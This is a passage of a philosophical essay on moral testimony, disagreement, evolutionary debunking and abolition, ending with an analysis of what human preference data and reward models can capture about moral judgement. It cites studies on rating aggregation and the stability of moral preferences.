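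A realist could answer that moral experts exist but are hard to identify. McGrath herself observes that we have no independent access to the moral facts, so we can rank other people's moral judgement only using our own. Sliwa replies that Eleanor has no independent check on her own judgement either, so the lack of one cannot explain why she should prefer her own judgement to her friend's. Sliwa adds that we trust other people's eyesight and arithmetic, although we can test these only with our own. Her second reply is weaker, because we can also check eyesight against touch and what happens next.

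*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes another way for realists to explain why moral deference seems odd. A controversial practice such as abortion may be a borderline case, where there is a fact about whether it is permissible but nobody can discover it. There would then be no experts on the questions where we most want them. But this does not explain why it would be odd to defer on an easier question.

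### Peter and the wedding

Deference doesn't always seem odd. In a 1999 article, the philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and racism but is not good at recognising them. He notices flagrant cases, and some subtler ones when other people explain them. But when the women he lives with call someone who wants to join their household sexist, he sometimes cannot see their reasons, or why those reasons count as evidence. Jones thinks he should accept what they say. This seems right, since he has good grounds for thinking they notice things he misses. If he waited until he could see for himself, he might wait a long time, and the women would have to live with the results.

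Sliwa argues that ordinary life is full of such cases. An engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. A journalist about to travel to a war zone asks whether avoiding her family's questions would be lying. A girl asks someone outside her circle whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. Each has a good reason to trust another person's judgement over their own. The couple may be biased because they would pay any shortfall themselves, and the girl because she likes her friends. The adviser may also be better at telling such cases apart, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

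Hills would call these requests for advice. The hearer examines advice critically and uses it to guide her own thinking. But for someone who distrusts her own judgement, more thinking may be a mistake. After hearing that it would be unfair to ask for more money, the couple could easily find a reason why their case is different.

The people in Sliwa's examples already accept that they should be fair, honest and kind, and they need help only in applying these ideas. Eleanor, by contrast, gets a new moral principle from her friend. Sliwa thinks the trouble in her case is that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about eating meat, so even a generally reliable friend may be unreliable on this question. Similarly, if experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet or a fake, its owner can't settle the matter by picking one expert to believe. In another case, Sam sees a child drowning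 and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his suit. Sliwa thinks this disturbs us because Sam doesn't know the answer, but that since he doesn't, he should certainly make the call.

Sliwa is convincing about Sam but less so about Eleanor. Hills points out that if controversy makes Eleanor's friend unreliable, it should make Eleanor distrust her own conclusions too. That would give her a reason to suspend judgement rather than make up her own mind, though thinking for herself would at least show her what the disagreement is about.

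David Enoch (2014) defends deference more directly in *A defense of moral deference*. He holds that, other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Suppose Eleanor would judge a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and her friend 90 per cent. Deferring to her friend would reduce her risk of acting wrongly from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. If she insisted on thinking for herself, she would expose others to a greater risk for the sake of her own moral development. Enoch concludes that deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and even required, though he agrees that something about it seems fishy and tries to explain why.

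His argument is hard to resist when a mistake would harm someone else. But it supports acting on the friend's verdict more clearly than believing it. Eleanor could give up meat as a precaution while remaining undecided about whether eating it is wrong. Similarly, a hunter who is unsure whether something in the bushes is a deer or a man should hold his fire, but he need not conclude that it is a man.

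### How people judge those who defer

The whole debate starts from how deference seems, and Andow (2019), in *Why don’t we trust moral testimony?*, tested whether it seems that way to people who are not professional philosophers. He asked 301 people online about a single kind of claim each: that a painting is large, that a painting is beautiful, or that an action is immoral. They imagined learning this from a friend or from first-hand experience. On a sliding scale from −100 to 100, they rated whether it would be legitimate to rely solely on that source, and whether someone who did so would know that the claim was true. The average ratings for size and immorality were as follows:

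| Question and source | The painting is large | The action is immoral |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, from experience | 47 | 31 |
| Legitimate, from a friend | −1 | −32 |
| Knowledge, from experience | 46 | 37 |
| Knowledge, from a friend | 47 | −22 |

Participants thought a friend's word, like their own experience, gave them knowledge of a painting's size, but they denied that it gave them knowledge that an action was immoral. When they rated legitimacy, however, they preferred experience to a friend's word in both cases, and the preference was not reliably stronger for immorality than for size. The results were much the same for claims about beauty as for moral claims, so whatever is odd about deferring to others is probably not peculiar to ethics.

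Andow also asked participants how common disagreement and deception are with moral and descriptive claims. They thought both were more common with moral claims, and each belief statistically accounted for about a third of the gap in how legitimate it seemed to rely on a friend. These shares overlap, so they cannot be added together. Neither belief explained a significant part of the gap in knowledge, which was the clearest result. Disbelief in moral facts does not seem to explain the knowledge gap either. Participants were more inclined to think that there is a fact about whether people may hit others because they feel like it than about whether the Empire State Building is large, though these may not be typical examples.

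Hills thinks that deference gives people moral knowledge without understanding. Andow's participants denied that it gives even knowledge, which he sees as a challenge to her view. He admits that the participants may not distinguish between knowledge and understanding.

*Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (Brick, 2024) reports two later experiments testing Andreas Mogensen's proposed explanation that people who defer on moral matters seem not to be true to themselves. In the first, 451 Americans read about Eleanor. In one version she believes her friend and becomes a vegetarian, and in the other she reaches the same conclusion by thinking the matter through. On a five-point scale, participants felt less positive about her when she deferred (2.9 against 3.6) and were less inclined to say she was being true to herself (2.5 against 3.8). Her apparent inauthenticity statistically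 explained part of the difference in how they felt about her.

The second experiment, with about 900 people, added a version in which Eleanor asks her friend how to cook meat. People again found her somewhat less authentic if she took her friend's word for it, but they felt equally positive about her either way, rating her 4.9 on a seven-point scale. When the question was whether eating meat is wrong, they rated her 4.1 if she deferred and 4.8 if she did not.

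Since 4 was the neutral point, people did not on average disapprove of Eleanor's moral deference, though they liked her less for it. The two stories also differ in more than their subject, since only the moral one says that Eleanor defers "rather than thinking further" about the issues. Participants may have rated her lower for laziness, as they might also have done if she had refused to think about how to cook. Brick suggests that they may have suspected her of posing by passing off a borrowed opinion as her own. People can dislike laziness and posing without thinking that a friend's word is poor evidence.

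### New evidence and bare verdicts

Misak needs testimony because one person's life supplies too few challenges to a moral belief, but not all testimony challenges a belief. Suppose Eleanor thinks it is fine to eat pork, partly because she assumes that pigs die calmly. A man who works in a slaughterhouse tells her that many of them scream and struggle. His account conflicts with her assumption whatever he thinks about eating meat. She can ask him how often it happens, compare his account with those of other workers, or go and look. She might then revise her view of eating pork, or decide that slaughterhouses should change their methods. If he also gives an evaluative report, describing the day he came to feel that the work was wrong, she can consider whether the same things move her.

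The friend who says only that eating meat is wrong tells Eleanor much less. Her verdict can still be evidence, as a moral reaction can, but only if she is more likely to call a practice wrong when it is wrong than when it is not. If she would have said the same thing either way because everyone she knows is a vegetarian, Eleanor has learned nothing about whether eating meat is wrong.

Eleanor can get some evidence of how reliable her friend's moral judgement is by asking her related questions or recalling whether she has judged well before, as Sliwa suggests. Perhaps the friend objected to several things that Eleanor defended at the time and later regretted. That would be better evidence than constant agreement, which might show only that the two share the same prejudices. It would still be weaker than a weather forecaster's record, because Eleanor has to use her own moral judgement to decide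 when her friend was right.

Once the friend explains herself, her verdict usually matters less. If she says that pigs suffer and that people can eat well without them, Eleanor can weigh these reasons herself. The verdict then adds only that someone sensible finds them sufficient. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferential from cooperative testimony, and argues that the cooperative kind can give people moral understanding as well. Misak's article about intensive care invites readers to cooperate in a similar way. Misak claims special authority for narrators only about what an experience was like and how they reacted to it. Others can dispute the evaluations they base on it.

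Peter is an exception, because he may not see why the women's reasons matter even after he has heard them. He can learn from their verdict that he is missing something, which he couldn't learn from the reasons alone. He also has reason to trust them that doesn't depend on agreeing with them, since they have probably experienced more sexism than he has. And he may later be able to partly check their verdict by seeing how the man behaves toward them. As far as we know, Eleanor's friend has no comparable advantage, and no later event would show Eleanor that eating meat had been wrong.

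A belief accepted on another person's word can still be a genuine belief by Misak's standard, since Eleanor would presumably give hers up if she learned that her friend had been joking. But her belief responds only to evidence about her friend. If Eleanor reads about a farm where pigs live well and die without pain, she can't tell whether this counts against her new belief, because she doesn't know whether her friend objects to the suffering or to the killing. She also can't take the belief's survival as a sign that it is indefeasible, because she doesn't know which challenges it has survived. Hills values moral understanding mainly for the sake of virtue and worthy action. Misak has a different reason to value it, since people who understand a belief's grounds know what would count against it.

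The difference matters most when speakers disagree. Suppose a second friend, just as reliable as the first, tells Eleanor that eating meat is not wrong. If she has only their verdicts, they cancel out and leave her as undecided as when she started. If she asks them why, she may find that one was thinking of factory farms and the other of a deer shot in the wild, and that both could be right.

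## When moral experiences conflict, which should be discounted?

Eleanor's two friends may turn out to agree once they explain themselves, because they were thinking of different animals. Other conflicts are harder to explain away. Misak's sadist, for example, thinks his abuse was good because he enjoyed it, while his victim thinks he wronged her. They can agree about what he did, how much he enjoyed it and how much it hurt, and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

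One way to avoid choosing between conflicting accounts of moral experience is to say that each is true for the person who gives it. Misak thinks this is incoherent, because an account can be evidence about right and wrong only if other people can criticise it. If a sadist and his victim can't both be right, their hearers have to discount at least one of their moral conclusions, and they need a way to do so that doesn't just favour the person they already agree with.

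### Disagreement that nobody can explain

Wiggins thinks that people in such a conflict have good reason to be disturbed by it. Suppose the victim is convinced that the sadist wronged her, but nobody comes to agree with her, however carefully she explains why. Wiggins argues that if she can't say what prevents them from seeing it, she can't rule out that either she is wrong or "there was just nothing at issue". There is nothing at issue, for example, between someone who prefers chocolate ice cream and someone who prefers vanilla. Misak says the same of the choice between giving to Oxfam and giving to a local charity. That seems doubtful, since a donor could change her mind because she learned that one charity saves many more lives than the other.

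Misak takes Wiggins's point to allow three responses. We can explain how the other person made a mistake, explain why he was badly placed to see what we saw, or doubt our own judgement. Sometimes the sufferer should doubt her own judgement. A nurse who stopped the delirious Misak from pulling out her breathing tube would have drawn a very different moral from the struggle than Misak did, and the nurse would have been right.

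A disagreement that nobody can explain can still be about something real. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, and they kept moving during the half century or so when most geologists rejected the idea. A bigger problem is that explanations for moral disagreement are as easy to invent as they are for a religious community that blames every objection on sin. The victim can say that cruelty has blinded the sadist, and the sadist can say that resentment has blinded her, so each explanation needs some support besides the fact that the other person disagrees.

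The victim has the stronger case. The sadist would have enjoyed hurting her whether or not he had any right to, so his enjoyment isn't evidence that he did. Her pain alone doesn't show that he wronged her, since surgeons also cause pain. But she can add that she begged him to stop and that he was only amusing himself, which he may well admit. He then needs a reason why his pleasure should count for more than her pain. Misak lists objections he would have to answer, such as that he violated a basic right or did far more harm than good, but she takes no position on which succeed. These objections are moral claims, so hearers need some moral beliefs of their own to settle the conflict.

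### Moral blindness on Robben Island

In *Truth, Politics, Morality*, Misak discusses people who are morally blind, such as the warders on Robben Island, off Cape Town. The South African government imprisoned opponents of apartheid there, including Nelson Mandela from 1964 to 1982. For years the white warders watched the political prisoners, none of whom were white, dig in a lime quarry. They gave African prisoners less food than Indian prisoners, and short trousers instead of long ones. A warder could see all this every day without noticing anything wrong.

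If a colour-blind man says that a red wire and a green wire match, we don't treat this as evidence that they do, because we can show in other ways that he can't tell red from green. Likewise, we need more than a warder's disagreement with the prisoners to call him morally blind. We have much more in this case, since he grew up in a society whose laws and schools treated black people as inferior, his wages depended on the system, and he probably knew very little about the lives of the men he guarded. An outsider could find out all of this without first deciding whether apartheid was wrong.

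Misak argues against ruling out whole groups as witnesses, so on her view moral inquirers should not leave warders out altogether. She holds that a true belief would withstand everyone's experience, and nobody can know that a group's experience contains no challenge to a belief before hearing from its members. People who are blind to one wrong may also see others clearly, and a group may contain exceptions. Mandela recalls in his autobiography that the African National Congress tried to educate even its enemies, because it believed that prison warders too could change. An inquirer who excluded all warders would miss any who came to think the prisoners' treatment unjust. Such a warder would be an unusually good witness, because his upbringing, wages and colleagues would all have inclined him to accept that treatment.

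The apartheid government excluded a class of people when it denied black South Africans the vote, and a rule that let inquirers dismiss whole groups would have suited it. Misak's requirement is fairly modest, since inquirers have to hear the warders but can then give most of them little weight.

### Discounting people out of prejudice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes how discounting can go wrong. A speaker suffers a credibility deficit if hearers give her word less weight than it deserves. This may be an innocent mistake, for example when an honest speaker looks shifty. But if the cause is prejudice against the speaker's social group, Fricker thinks the hearers do the speaker an injustice.

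One of her examples comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A white jury in Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of raping a white woman, although his disabled left arm makes it very unlikely that he caused her injuries. He testifies that he used to help her with chores because he felt sorry for her. The jurors could have learned something from his pity about her life, which was lonely and violent. But the white people in the courtroom dislike his saying so, because they do not think a black man is entitled to pity a white woman.

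The jurors' reason for discounting Robinson's testimony is his race, which they could have cited whatever he said. This undermines any claim that they were only doing what Misak recommends and explaining why a witness was mistaken or lying. The explanation of the warders' blindness, by contrast, concerns how they came to hold particular beliefs about their prisoners. It would fail if, for example, a warder turned out to have grown up among black neighbours whom his family treated as equals.

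Fricker describes a second kind of injustice, in which a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of their experience. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University in the early 1970s, where a professor repeatedly groped her. She eventually left her job, and when she applied for unemployment benefit she could say only that she had left for personal reasons. The state refused her claim. The women who took up her case found that many of them had similar stories, and they settled on the term "sexual harassment".

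This is a reason to be careful with Misak's requirement that an experience be communicable. Wood could have described what the professor did, but without a name for it, hearers could easily have mistaken it for flirting and her distress for a lack of humour. If they had discounted whatever she couldn't explain well, they would have discounted good evidence. Fricker thinks hearers who suspect themselves of prejudice should give a speaker more credit than they are first inclined to. This is sensible, although nobody can say precisely how much more, and hearers can give too much.

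### Did evolution distort every moral judgement?

Prejudiced hearers discount some people too much. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that if realism about value is true, we would have to discount nearly everything anyone reports about right and wrong. Realists in her sense think that some truths about value don't depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

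Street starts from the premise that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on what people value. People in many times and places have thought that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay help, and that those who deliberately harm them deserve to suffer for it. Creatures who thought the reverse would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to have related tendencies, such as helping those who have groomed them or shared food. Street suggests that our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies to experience something as called for, rather than whole moral judgements, and that our considered judgements would be very different if those tendencies had been. If we had evolved more like lions, for instance, men might often feel that killing another male's young was called for. She admits that the details are speculative.

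Realists have to say how this influence relates to the truths they believe in, and Street thinks neither possible answer works:

1. Suppose there is no relation. Then selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever helped them reproduce, wherever the truth lay. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could arrive only by luck, so most of our judgements about value are probably false.
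2. Suppose there is a relation, because ancestors who grasped truths about value had more surviving children. This is a scientific hypothesis, and it has a better rival. People who felt they should repay help did well because they repaid it, and this would have paid off whether or not the feeling was correct. A Venus flytrap likewise benefits from snapping shut on an insect without grasping any reason to do so.

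Street prefers the second hypothesis in step 2 partly because it is simpler, since it does not need independent truths about value to explain anything. Harman makes a similar objection with his example of the burning cat.

The natural objection to step 1 is that people can also correct their moral judgements by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But we have to rely on some moral judgements to reflect on others, and if selection distorted them all, she says, we are sorting through contaminated materials "with contaminated tools". The prison officer who checks his pity against his other moral reactions would then be comparing one unreliable reaction with another.

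Street thinks it far-fetched that most of our judgements about value are false, so she concludes that we should give up realism. If truths about value depend on our attitudes, then selection helped to shape those truths too, and we don't need luck to explain why many of our judgements are correct. Misak may be able to accept this. She thinks any moral facts depend heavily on human practices and natures. On one view that Street counts as antirealist, a person's reasons depend on what she would judge once she had brought all her judgements into balance, which is fairly close to Misak's account of truth. But Misak would have to allow that a moral belief might be indefeasible only for creatures like us, since intelligent lions who inquired as far as they could might end up with different moral beliefs.

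### Replies on behalf of realism

In their main reply, realists accept that selection did not favour moral beliefs for being true, but look for another reason why many of them would be true. David Enoch suggested in 2010 that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led us to value what helps us survive, so if survival is good, many of the things we value will be good too, although their goodness played no part in selection.

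Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma, and if not, they can accept the other. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. By contrast, Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the hypothesis that Street rejects in step 2 and argues that the main objections to it are flawed.

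The obvious objection is that Enoch's reply assumes what Street has put in doubt. Natural selection would have led us to believe that survival is good whether or not it was. Realists can answer, as Misak does about perception, that nobody can defend a basic source of belief without relying on it at some point. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the related response that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which many people find much harder to give up.

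Enoch's reply seems to show that an evolutionary origin is not by itself a reason to discount every moral judgement, but it does not show that any particular judgement is reliable. The murdered man's sister, for instance, is angry at the prisoner. Street's premise explains her anger very well, since a tendency to retaliate would have deterred attackers whether or not they deserved to suffer. She may be right that he deserves to hang, but she needs support other than the strength of her anger or the fact that most people in her position would share it.

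### What changed people's minds about slavery?

Anderson faces a similar worry about circularity in her work on the abolition of slavery. Most people today think abolition was moral progress, but they are judging it by the beliefs it helped to produce. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how we can know, without begging the question, that people learned something and didn't merely change their minds. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes evaluating the process of change instead of its outcome. If people reached the new belief by reducing bias and trying out new ways of living, we have some reason to think it is better than the old one.

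The bias she has in mind comes partly from whom people listened to. In 1781 the crew of the British slave ship Zong threw more than 130 Africans into the sea, and the owners claimed insurance money for them. At the trial in 1783, the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Mansfield, said that the case "was the same as if horses had been thrown overboard" (Morgan, *Ending the Slave Trade*, 2010). No African who had been on the ship gave evidence. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave living in England, learned of the case from a letter in a newspaper and ran to tell the campaigner Granville Sharp (Mother Jones, *Against All Odds*, 2004). The House of Commons dismissed the first Quaker petition against the slave trade in 1783. In 1789 Equiano published his autobiography, which went through nine editions in his lifetime, and in 1792 the Commons voted to end the trade gradually.

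In a 2015 address on the American case, Anderson argues that the methods moral philosophers favour did little to correct slaveholders. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, for example, but a slaveholder could answer that he treated his slaves as he would want to be treated if he were a slave. Many people on both sides accepted that human beings were equal before God, but disputed what this meant on earth. White abolitionists also shared some of the slaveholders' racist and authoritarian assumptions, so making everyone's principles and judgements consistent didn't clearly help their case.

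Anderson gives more credit to active resistance. Black people, enslaved and free, took a large part in it by escaping, rebelling, petitioning, lecturing and writing. *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018) explains that, on this view, moral inquiry can include action as well as talk. A slaveholder who believes that his slaves are content has to explain why they keep running away. In 1851 the Louisiana doctor Samuel Cartwright blamed a mental illness that he named drapetomania, whose main symptom was running away. His reasoning has the same fault as the jurors' in Lee's novel, because he could have used the diagnosis to dismiss any slave who objected to slavery by leaving.

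Arguments did change some people's minds. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) opens with William Henry Brisbane, a proslavery minister. An argument shook his confidence in 1835, and he later freed his slaves. Anderson's claim is better understood as one about what it took to change a whole society.

The same lecture treats emancipation as a series of experiments in living, in places including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. People disagreed about what these experiments tested. In Jamaica, many freed people left the sugar estates to farm their own plots, and sugar production fell. Planters concluded that emancipation had failed. A family that now grew its own food and chose its own hours could see the same events as a success. Anderson argues that disputes like this, in which freed people contested the terms of their work, were critical in shaping how society understood freedom.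 She thinks people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases if everyone affected can help set up such experiments and interpret the results.

### How far does the history support Anderson?

Considering evidence from both slaveholders and enslaved people is less biased than considering only the stronger party's, and slaveholders had long been able to keep enslaved people's evidence out of courts and legislatures. A slaveholder could rightly object that enslaved people were biased too, since they had the most to gain from abolition, but Anderson does not need to replace one interested party with another.

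It is harder to tell how much of the change was learning. The United States abolished slavery after a civil war, and defeat can make people stop defending an institution without persuading them that it was wrong. Anderson also chose a case whose outcome almost everybody now approves of. To find out how reliable the process is, we would also need to look at changes we might reject. The American temperance movement also petitioned, marched and publicised the suffering of people whom politicians had ignored, the wives and children of drunkards. It won a national ban on alcohol in 1920, which Americans repealed in 1933. So a movement can use many of the same methods and still be mistaken about what to do, although living with the ban helped people notice the mistake.

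Some victims, such as animals, can never argue their own case. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, after people had worked out from their own observations and sympathies that they should treat animals better. This suggests that moral beliefs can sometimes be corrected without resistance by the victims. Anderson's history is good evidence that the powerful are bad judges of what they do to people they don't listen to, but weaker evidence that any particular method of correcting them leads to the truth.

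### What does a belief gain by surviving tests?

The belief that slavery is permissible survived for thousands of years, but its defenders seldom had to answer the people best placed to object. The belief that slavery is wrong has a better record because it has survived challenges as different as the hostility of slaveholders, arguments from scripture, predictions of economic ruin and the experience of emancipation.

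Surviving many tests is much stronger evidence for a belief if the tests could fail in different ways. Suppose each test has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a false belief. If the tests are independent, a false belief has about a 3 per cent chance (0.7^10) of surviving ten of them. If passing one test guarantees passing the rest, the chance is still 70 per cent. The probability that a surviving belief is false also depends on how plausible it was beforehand.

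This also applies to agreement. The belief in a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus in the nineteenth century. But the Columbia University historian Christopher Brown argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that abolition was not inevitable. Slaves rebelled in many civilisations, and some people questioned slavery, but only the British movement of the eighteenth century grew into a lasting and successful campaign. If opposition to slavery spread across the world largely from one source, then most of the countries that agree did not reach the belief independently.

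Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem with surveys. Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally variable, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, every report counts in full, and if r is 1, all the reports together count as one. With 1,000 reports and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10. Collecting a million reports would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 10 at this correlation. Fifty reports with a correlation of 0.01 would count as about 34. So if a thousand warders went through the same schools and the same training, their agreement that the prisoners had no complaint might add little to what the first few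 said. A smaller group that included prisoners, visitors and former warders could be more informative. If Street is right about natural selection, however, even the most varied group of people will share some sources of error.

The formula shows how much dependence matters, but it is not a rule for settling moral questions by vote. Moral judgements are not estimates of a quantity on a common scale, and nobody can measure the correlation between people's moral errors without already knowing which judgements are mistaken. The formula also leaves out the reasons people give. A thousand planters might agree that the fall in sugar production showed emancipation in Jamaica had failed, and one freed woman could show them their mistake by explaining why she had stopped cutting cane.

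## What could data on human preferences supply for AI?

Developers of AI chatbots can easily collect large amounts of preference data, meaning records of which of two or more answers people chose or rated higher, but they seldom hear people explain their judgments. Misak does not discuss AI in her article on experience and narrative, so applying her account to these data extends it. The extension is worth trying because developers use people's reactions to shape how a chatbot answers moral questions, and Misak has a view about what such reactions are worth.

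### From comparisons to a score

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text by training on a vast amount of it. This does not teach it which of many plausible answers people would want, so developers often add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers compare answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the workers' choices by scoring each answer. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

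The usual link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, the probability that someone prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both scores would change no prediction. A score therefore doesn't show whether an answer is any good, only how it compares with others.

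Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the state may hang murderers. Answer A defends hanging, and answer B sets out the arguments on both sides. A thousand people compare the two, and 600 prefer A. In the formula, this result corresponds to a difference equal to the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41.

This number could come from a thousand people who all waver, each choosing A six times out of ten, or from 600 who firmly prefer A and 400 who firmly prefer B. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two cases, because waverers would repeat their first choice only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while people with firm preferences would always repeat theirs. A moral inquirer would want to know which population she was dealing with, because waverers may need more time or information, whereas a disagreement between two firm camps needs explaining. But the difference in scores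 is 0.41 in both cases, and if these are the only two answers, a chatbot trained to give the higher-scoring one will always defend hanging.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, described preference-based methods as the most popular way to align language models, that is, to make them behave as people want. They said providers were actively using these methods on GPT-4 and other models. They also described an alternative, constitutional AI, in which a language model makes the comparisons by applying a short list of written principles. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these descriptions do not establish how much the leading laboratories' 2026 systems depend on human comparisons rather than comparisons by other models. Researchers were still publishing new collections of human preferences in July 2026.

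### What a single score hides

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's training data, such as the group a person belongs to, a passing lapse of judgement, or the instructions the person was following. They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs of answers, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each alternative.

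This ranking can go against a majority. Suppose there is a third answer, C, in which the chatbot refuses to discuss hanging. The 600 supporters of hanging rank the answers A, B, C, and the 400 opponents rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time, but everyone prefers B to C, so B's average is 70 per cent. The reward model will rank B first, although most people prefer A to B.

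The supporters could prevent this by falsely claiming to prefer a refusal to the balanced answer. B's average would then fall to 40 per cent and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how developers will use their choices may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to each person. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 per cent of customers each lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the rest each gain 10. Mentioning it would bring an average benefit of 1.2 points, but would score about 1.39 lower than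 leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. If people's errors follow the same pattern for every answer, the standard method ranks answers by average benefit, so ordinary inconsistency in people's choices need not do much harm. But average benefit isn't a safe moral standard either. They warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Misak's sadist would presumably report a very strong preference.

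They also tested reward models using a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. People had chosen the more helpful answer in one half of the dataset and the more harmless answer in the other. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, with no labels in the combined data to show which question people had been answering. They then checked whether each model gave a higher score to a safe or a harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

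| Comparisons used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had averaged people's answers to two different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where people's choices conflict. When they judged answers by the bottom of this range, one such model preferred the harmful answer only 13.4 per cent of the time and agreed with people about helpfulness 66.2 per cent of the time. This is an improvement, though they measured it on reward models, not finished chatbots. A developer can use a wide range to find possible conflicts, but she still has to work out what they are about.

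### What a comparison is in Misak's terms

In Misak's terms, a comparison is at most a very brief reactive report. It records that answer A struck someone as better than answer B, but not what struck him about it. It may not even be a reactive report, because for Misak an experience forces itself on a person's judgement, and someone who finds both answers equally bad still has to pick one if there is no third option. A worker who follows a company's guidelines on what counts as helpful may also be applying the guidelines rather than reporting a reaction of his own.

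The 600 people who preferred the defence of hanging gave a verdict without its grounds, like Eleanor's friend who says only that eating meat is wrong. Their preference is not an evaluative report, because it doesn't give anyone else a way to reach the same judgement. Counting such verdicts can only begin a moral discussion.

Preference data also give critics no way to question the reasons behind a choice. The prison officer's colleagues can ask him what moved him, but nobody can ask the 600 whether they had considered wrongful convictions. A critic can change the score by finding more people who prefer B, or by persuading the developer to remove some comparisons, but neither would show that anyone had a bad reason for preferring A. Because the score changes only when the set of recorded choices changes, it isn't responsive to reasons, as a genuine belief in Misak's sense must be.

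### Do people make the same moral choice twice?

Most surveys used to train AI ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same moral questions up to 20 times. Participants recruited online decided which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs were repeated throughout the study. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the facts about them to make the repeats harder to notice.

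In the larger of two studies, Boerstler and colleagues analysed the answers of 52 people. On three easy pairs, people agreed with one another and with themselves about 99 per cent of the time. On three hard pairs, each person gave their more frequent answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time on average. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

One of the hard pairs split participants almost evenly. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose A 52.9 per cent of the time. If everyone had chosen A with that probability each time, they would have made their own more frequent choice in only about 60 per cent of 20 presentations, on average. The actual figure was 86 per cent, so most of the split came from steady differences between people,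 though people also wavered somewhat. A developer who asked each person only once could not have discovered this.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the wavering. People averaged 13.7 seconds on this pair when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. They wavered more when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

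Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. Part of this instability comes from training on only 60 answers, since models of an imaginary person who followed fixed rules matched on only 89 per cent. But the rest suggests that an AI system trained on someone's answers from Monday might decide some cases differently from one trained on her answers from Thursday.

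A changed answer can still have value, because a person may change it for a good reason. Orwell changed his mind about punishment twice. But the experiment recorded only what people chose, so its data can't show whether someone who changed their answer had noticed something new or was just undecided.

### The reasons behind a 60/40 split

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans between January and July 2024 and asked them to explain such choices. Every participant considered two of the hard pairs from the earlier experiments. In one pair, patient A had a dependent but would gain only 10 years of life, and patient B had no dependents but would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A, a 60/40 split, which would again give a difference of about 0.41.

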